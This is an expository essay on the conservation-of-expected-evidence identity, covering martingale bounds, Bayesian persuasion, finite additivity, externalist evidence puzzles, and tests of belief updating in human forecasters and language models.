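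Over a sequence of observations, the expected sum of the squared changes in belief is at most p(1 − p), where p is the starting belief. If p is 0.5, the limit is 0.25, which allows an average of at most 25 changes of 0.1; if p is 0.9, the limit is 0.09, which allows an average of at most nine. The expected sum equals the limit if the evidence eventually settles the question, and is lower if some doubt remains.

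Large swings back and forth are especially unlikely. By the maximal inequality, a belief that has fallen to 0.2 has at most a 1/4 chance of ever rising to 0.8, and one that has risen to 0.8 has at most a 1/4 chance of ever falling back to 0.2. The chance of ten such swings is less than one in a million. Denain and Steinhardt suggest using this bound to spot bad forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. A forecast that keeps swinging is probably badly calibrated, but one can't tell from the swings how to correct it.

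Doob used a bound on repeated swings to prove that, with probability 1, a sequence of beliefs like this converges to a limit. The limit need not be 0 or 1, since the evidence may never be enough to decide the question.

### What a plan can change

A plan can change how far apart the possible posteriors are, but not their average. One commenter on the post gave the example of a ball that has a 50% chance of being under a cup. Your belief stays at 50% if you leave the cup alone, but goes to 0% or 100%, with equal probability, if you lift it. The commenter thought the whole skill of testing a hypothesis lay in getting the right spread of future beliefs.

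There is no other restriction on the spread. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that for any set of posteriors whose weighted average is the prior, some experiment would produce it. To produce a posterior m with probability w from a prior p, their experiment gives the corresponding result with probability mw/p if the hypothesis is true and (1 − m)w/(1 − p) if it is false.

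Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both give guilt a prior probability of 0.3, and the judge will convict if the evidence raises the probability of guilt to at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome honestly.

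With no investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that reveals the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent.

| Investigation | Possible posteriors for guilt | Chance of conviction |
|---|---|---|
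| None | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reveals the truth | 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.7 | 30% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 0.5 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.4 | 60% |

The average posterior is 0.3 in every row. In the last row, the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, so half of those convicted are innocent. The judge updates correctly and knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation. No other plan could convict a larger share of defendants, because the maximal inequality says that a belief starting at 0.3 has at most a 0.3/0.5, or 60%, chance of reaching 0.5.

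The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes abruptly at 0.5. Evidence that lowers the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0 does not hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway. The best plan therefore either lowers the judge's belief to 0 or raises it just enough to convict. If the judge instead set a fine proportional to the probability of guilt, the expected fine would be the same under every investigation, so the prosecutor would have nothing to gain.

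The plan also depends on knowing the prior. If the judge's prior were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the same investigation would raise the judge's belief in guilt to at most about 0.44, and the judge would never convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) addresses this problem with an experienced judge who knows the prior probability of guilt and an inexperienced prosecutor who does not.

Yudkowsky's statement that one can only test a theory, and never seek to confirm it, is a little too strong. Someone who wants their confidence to pass a particular threshold can choose the experiment most likely to achieve this. They can even make a small rise almost certain if they accept a small risk of a large fall. But they cannot expect either approach to raise their confidence on average.

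### Experiments with infinitely many results

The proofs so far assume that the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1. This follows from the ordinary sum rule, or finite additivity, when the number of results is finite, but an infinite list of results requires countable additivity. A reasoner who accepts only finite additivity can believe in de Finetti's fair lottery, in which some ticket is certain to win although each has probability 0.

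Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) that such a reasoner can design an experiment that is certain to raise their confidence in a hypothesis H. One such experiment uses a coin and de Finetti's lottery. Someone has generated a positive whole number. If H is true, they tossed a fair coin until it came up heads and counted the tosses, so 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. If H is false, there is a 1/2 chance they did the same and a 1/2 chance they drew a ticket from the lottery. The reasoner gives H a prior of 1/2 and is about to see the number.

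The lottery adds nothing to the probability of any particular number, so every number is exactly twice as probable if H is true as if it is false. The reasoner therefore knows before looking that whichever number they see will raise the probability of H from 1/2 to 2/3.

The lottery accounts for the missing counterevidence. The probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the chance that the number came from the lottery, which adds nothing to the probability of any number the reasoner could see. The calculation 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 is the same as for the cable guy at 10 am, but there the remaining 1/4 was the chance that he had already come, which would have lowered belief in "afternoon" to 0.

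Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, calls a result like this only "seemingly paradoxical", but it can cost the reasoner money. They would pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if H is false, then sell it for 34p whatever number they saw. They would be certain to lose 16p, so they would be better off paying a few pence not to see the number.

Yudkowsky briefly addressed infinite cases in the comments on his post, telling Barkley that he was an "infinite set atheist" and that all real-world problems are finite. He argued that if an infinite scenario violates the rule, this proves something is wrong with the scenario. He cited Jaynes's principle that one may assume an infinity only as the proven limit of a finite problem. Barkley replied that he had no problem with infinities that are not mere limits.

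Jaynes's principle works well here. Suppose the lottery has 1,000 tickets. A number below 10 still raises the probability of H, usually to about 2/3. A number from 10 to 1,000 lowers it, usually to almost nothing, and there is about a 1/4 chance of seeing one. The expected posterior is exactly 1/2. With a million tickets, the numbers that lower the probability start at 20 instead of 10, and the expected posterior is still 1/2. Adding tickets moves the counterevidence to larger numbers, and it disappears only if one starts with an infinite lottery.

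Yudkowsky's argument that a violation refutes the scenario is weaker, because it assumes the rule that Barkley was asking him to justify. A reasoner who believes in the infinite lottery has broken none of the ordinary axioms, so ruling the lottery out because it violates the identity in effect adds an axiom. The certain loss of 16p is a reason to add it, but de Finetti knew that his lottery conflicted with countable additivity and took this as a reason to reject the axiom.

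Refusing to assume infinities also limits which theorems one can use. *Beyond Finite Additivity* describes countable additivity as indispensable for theorems that hold "with probability one", including those Bayesians use to argue that opinions will converge, though it leaves open whether to adopt the axiom. Someone who accepts only finite problems cannot take Doob's result that beliefs settle down as literally true of an endless series of observations, and has to replace it with statements about what will probably happen within a finite number of steps.

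Assuming only finite additivity makes little difference to anyone planning a real investigation. If there is a deadline and each observation has a finite number of possible results, optional stopping and the maximal inequality still hold. Checking once a minute also makes the cable guy example less puzzling. There is a 1 in 480 chance that he comes in the first minute and your belief in "afternoon" drops straight to 0, so you are no longer certain that it will ever rise.

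## When the identity binds a reasoner, and whether people and language models obey it

The identity is a theorem about present probabilities, and it applies to later beliefs only through the norm that one should condition on new evidence. Barkley's objection brought this out in the comments on *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, where Barkley concluded that Yudkowsky's law was true only by assumption. Yudkowsky offered to trade Dutch books with anyone who doubted that probability theory is valid in the real world. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together lose that person money whatever happens.

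### From an equation to a norm

Suppose a reasoner gives H and E a probability of 0.5 each, with P(H|E) = 0.6 and P(H|not-E) = 0.4. The reasoner plans to overreact, moving to 0.8 if E occurs and to 0.2 if it does not. They sell a bookmaker a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if H is true, on the agreement that the sale is cancelled if E does not occur. They also bet 10p on E at even odds. If E occurs, they then value the ticket at 80p and buy it back for that amount, losing 20p on the ticket and winning 10p on the bet. If E does not occur, the sale is cancelled and they lose the 10p bet, so they end up 10p poorer in both cases.

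Yet this reasoner satisfies the identity, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The identity is a weaker requirement than conditioning because it forbids plans that shift belief in one direction on average but permits overreactions that cancel out.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm in 1984 that does catch the overreaction. His reflection principle requires that

P(H | my later probability for H will be c) = c

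for every value c. Multiplying each c by the probability of ending up there, and adding, gives back the identity. The overreacting reasoner breaks the principle because they will reach 0.8 exactly when E occurs, and on the supposition that E occurs they now give H only 0.6.

Metodiev and colleagues prove that the identity singles out Bayes' rule if it must hold within every event that the data might reveal. Given any such event, the average of the later beliefs must equal the belief that Bayes' rule assigns on learning of the event. They note that a rival rule may still differ from Bayes' rule on a set of outcomes with probability 0, and that their assumptions include Bayes' rule itself. They say the argument is not circular because it shows that no other set of beliefs meets the requirement.

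The second caveat matters more than they allow. When the number of outcomes is finite, each single outcome is one of the events, and the requirement for a single outcome is simply that the rival belief equals the Bayesian one. The proof adds to that requirement only where individual outcomes have probability 0, as with a continuous measurement. It would give someone who doubted conditioning, as Barkley did, little reason to change their mind.

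### Forgetting, drugs and typefaces

The norm assumes that the later belief will come from conditioning on evidence. Someone who ate pasta last night is certain of it today, but in a year they may have forgotten and give it a probability of only 0.1. That is no reason to be less certain now. Likewise, a person who knows that a drug will soon make them 90% confident that they can fly should not start believing it before taking the drug.

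The philosopher Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, describes milder ways to steer one's own beliefs. A person could print the case for a claim in a clean, bold font and the case against it in Comic Sans, and would probably become more convinced of the claim. This changes their belief without changing what their evidence supports. Salow therefore compares present evidential support with expected later support, which rules out both the typeface and drug cases. Forgetting is still a problem because it removes evidence. For example, someone could ask a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, and then forget having asked.

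### Knowing what one has learned

Even a reasoner who forgets nothing can break the identity by failing to notice what they did not learn. For example, with three equally likely states, a, b and c, the reasoner might learn "not c" in a, "not a" in c, and both in b.

| State | What the reasoner learns | Belief in b, ignoring what they did not learn | Belief in b, taking it into account |
|---|---|---|---|
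| a | Not c | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | Not a and not c | 1 | 1 |
| c | Not a | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If the reasoner conditions only on what they learn, their belief in b starts at 1/3 and rises in every state. The derivation of the identity fails here because it needs mutually exclusive outcomes, and the propositions learned all include b, so their probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3 add up to 5/3. A reasoner who knows the set-up and also counts not learning a proposition as an outcome can work out exactly which state they are in, and their average belief in b returns to 1/3.

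Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can always tell if they have a given piece of evidence. Externalists about evidence hold that they sometimes cannot. On one such view, looking at a red wall in good light gives you conclusive evidence that it is red. If the wall is white and lit by a red lamp, you do not get that evidence, but you cannot tell that you lack it.

Salow uses this view to construct a scheme for becoming more confident that you are popular. You ask a friend who knows the truth to show you a red wall and let you hear a real bird if people like you. If they don't, the friend tosses a coin to decide whether to replace the wall with a white one under red light or the bird with a flute that sounds like one. If you are popular, you learn that both are real. If you are not, you learn that one of them is real, which rules out one of the two ways of being unpopular.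 This is the three-state case with popularity as b, so your evidence that you are popular grows whether or not you are.

Salow finds this absurd and blames the externalist account of evidence. The remedy is the access principle, on which your evidence always entails what is and is not part of it. Salow proves that no inquiry can be biased on average if the principle holds, evidence is always true, and no evidence is lost. Any failure of the principle would let some reasoner set up a biased inquiry. But Salow admits that accepting the principle is a radical step. A rational person can wrongly believe that a wall is red. If only truths count as evidence, the wall's being red is not part of their evidence, and by the access principle their evidence entails that it is not. Their honest mistake then looks like a failure of rationality.

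In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das gives a simple example. A person is 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. They split the remaining 1% equally between a white sandalwood wall under red light and a red wall of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. If looking and smelling work as the externalist supposes, their confidence rises in every case, to 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and to about 0.995 otherwise. Unlike Salow, Das concludes that if externalism and conditioning are both right, it can be irrational to gather and use evidence even when it is free.

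Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, keeps externalism as an option and gives up conditioning instead. Gallow's version of the scheme uses three cups. A friend hides a ball under cup 2 if you are popular and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows you an empty cup, but never cup 2. Conditioning on "the ball is not under cup 1", or on the same fact about cup 3, doubles the odds that you are popular. Repeating the exercise takes your confidence from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and ten rounds would take it to 99.8%. (Anyone who conditions on the fact that the friend *showed* them cup 1, and thinks the friend equally likely to show either cup when both are empty, stays at 1/3. The puzzle has the structure of the Monty Hall problem.)

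Gallow's replacement rule allows for reasoners who may respond wrongly to experience without realising it. Suppose a screen shows a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and you try to press the matching button, which sets your beliefs. Your hand shakes, so you hit the right button 80% of the time and each of its neighbours 10% of the time (the buttons form a circle). Button 2 should therefore not make you certain that the screen showed 2. It should give 2 a probability of 0.8, and 1 and 3 a probability of 0.1 each. In general, if e is the response you actually make, your new belief in H should be the sum, over everything experience might have taught, of

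P(H | experience taught f) × P(experience taught f | I respond with e)

Averaging over the possible responses removes e and leaves P(H), so the rule obeys the identity. For the number 2, the four buttons give probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, which average to the prior of 0.25. Gallow also proves that this strategy has the highest expected accuracy of those such a reasoner can carry out. For a reasoner who is certain to respond correctly, the rule reduces to conditioning on the fact that they learned what they did from experience.

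Salow and Gallow agree that no rational plan is guaranteed to make you more confident. They use the identity to test theories of evidence and updating, which is a stronger use than the algebra alone could justify.

### Choices that are themselves news

Several of the post's commenters raised Newcomb's problem. In it, a highly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing a smaller sum. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so one commenter proposed an exception to the rule for cases in which your choice is the evidence.

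One reply to this proposal was that people are usually unsure what they will choose. Suppose the predictor never errs and you are 95% sure that you will take only the closed box. You should then be 95% sure that it holds the million. Taking only that box raises this probability to 1, and taking both lowers it to 0. The fall is 19 times the size of the rise and 1/19 as likely, so the average is still 0.95.

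The reply preserves the identity, but Yudkowsky also infers from it that no plan can be expected to raise your confidence, and this has to hold for each plan separately. Given that you take only the closed box, your expected confidence is 1, which is higher than 0.95. The claim therefore needs the further premise that adopting the plan is not itself evidence about the hypothesis. Salow makes this premise explicit by setting aside cases such as a person who wonders whether they will develop lung cancer and can decide to smoke.

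### Consequences nobody has worked out

The axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so they describe a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Real reasoners change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. Metodiev and colleagues hold that if merely contemplating the possible data gives an analyst reason to adjust the prior, the original specification of the models was faulty or incomplete.

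Yudkowsky ran into the same issue in a 2021 essay about forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. He criticised forecasts that compare the computation an AGI would need with what a human brain uses. He thought that anyone who learned how the two kinds of machinery work would see enormous differences and drop the comparison. People who didn't know the specifics, he argued, should still be able to tell which way the specifics would move them. He described learning about a subject and then realising that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction.

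A LessWrong post from 2022, *Understanding Eliezer’s “Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction”*, interprets this as an application of the rule, even though it sounds like the predictable update that his 2007 post had ruled out. If nearly everything you could learn would raise your probability for H to a similar level, your prior does not equal your expected posterior, and the remedy is to raise the prior now. The equation then works like an instruction to set the prior equal to the expected posterior.

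In reply to the author's request for realistic examples, one reader of the post suggested the planning fallacy. Suppose a manager expects a project to take ten weeks, but there are five possible setbacks, each with a 30% chance of adding two weeks. News of any one of them would lengthen the estimate, and there is an 83% chance that at least one will occur. The expected delay is three weeks, so the estimate should already be thirteen. After that correction, a setback still lengthens the estimate, but each setback that fails to happen shortens it.

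Predicting the direction of an update is not enough to justify a correction, as the swan survey showed and one reader of the 2022 post pointed out. The person correcting their prior must also be right about what the facts would show. The post's author thought it arguable that brains and AGI would be similar in the ways that matter. The identity alone does not support the easy claim that an opponent would agree if they knew more.

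### Tests on forecasters, an algorithm and a market

An outside observer can test for violations without knowing what evidence a forecaster saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare movement, the sum of the squared changes in belief, with the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, the two are equal in expectation over any period, whether or not the question gets settled. Expected movement therefore can't exceed the initial p(1 − p), because uncertainty can't fall below zero.

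The reason is a line of algebra. If belief goes from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals

(2p − 1)(p − q)

The average of q is p, so this expression averages zero. Its average is positive if beliefs tend to drift back towards 0.5, and negative if they tend to drift away from it. At p = 0.5 the expression is always zero, so the test cannot detect a mistaken update from an even prior. It would miss the first update of the reasoner who overreacts from 0.5 to 0.8, but would detect the next one, when only 60% of the claims they held at 0.8 turn out to be true.

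Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty warranted. Forecasters whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable trait. An algorithm that estimated the home team's chances during baseball games from 2006 to 2010 moved its estimates slightly too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

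In their simple models, beliefs tend to move too much when people overreact to news or give too little weight to what they already knew. Too little movement points to underreaction or sufficiently strong confirmation bias. But the test alone cannot identify the cause. Large random errors in the recorded beliefs also add movement, although the authors found that modest errors and rounding made little difference.

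A wrong prior can also make beliefs move more than uncertainty falls. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a probability of 0.1, and 20% of them happen. Once the outcomes are known, the average movement is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.17, while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09. The forecaster may still have updated correctly from that prior. The identity averages over the reasoner's own probabilities, but a test on real events has to use the frequencies with which they occur. Augenblick and Rabin therefore assume a prior that matches the objective probability. If forecasts violate the identity in such a test, the fault could lie in the prior, the model of the evidence or the updating.

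### Tests on language models

Earlier work on language models gave mixed results. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property to test whether models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would, and rejected the hypothesis that they do. Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that models could follow Bayesian updating when they saw enough coin flips, even if they started with a biased prior.

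*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examined models as they reasoned toward an answer. It tested six, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since overtaken by newer models. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite challenges to their opinions, and paper acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the confidence it expressed from 0 to 1. "Belief" here means only this expressed confidence.

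The score is the slope of a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the belief before it. The slope should be zero under the identity. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains 0.08 more at each step than one that starts at 0.1. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had a positive slope. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference to the average slope across all the tests, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none.

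When a model debated the forecasting questions with a copy of itself, however, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, and none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from zero. The three negative slopes from solitary reasoning are odder. All came from paper decisions in which the model had been told to stick to its initial view.

He and colleagues call the positive slopes belief entrenchment and treat them as a sign of confirmation bias. Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the slopes, because if the judge rates an initial belief too high by chance, the next change will look too low, which lowers the slope. In Augenblick and Rabin's test, by contrast, random error pushes the result towards a violation. Two human raters also agreed fairly well with the judge (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), though each rated only about twenty problems.

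A more serious alternative explanation is that the models' opening estimates were too cautious. The models received no new outside evidence as they reasoned, so any change in belief came from working through what they already had. A model that opens with 0.6 when its information supports 0.7, and then reasons its way to 0.7, has a positive slope even though it ignored nothing. Its mistake was the opening estimate, like that of the manager who forgot to allow for setbacks.

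The accuracy results give some support to the entrenchment explanation, at least for forecasting. Larger slopes went with worse forecasts, and setups with a slope of about 0.04 did worse than answering 50% every time. One would not expect this pattern if the models were only correcting overly cautious first estimates. The researchers could not establish the same link for paper decisions and attributed this to noise in the decisions themselves. The Reddit opinions have no correct answers to check against.
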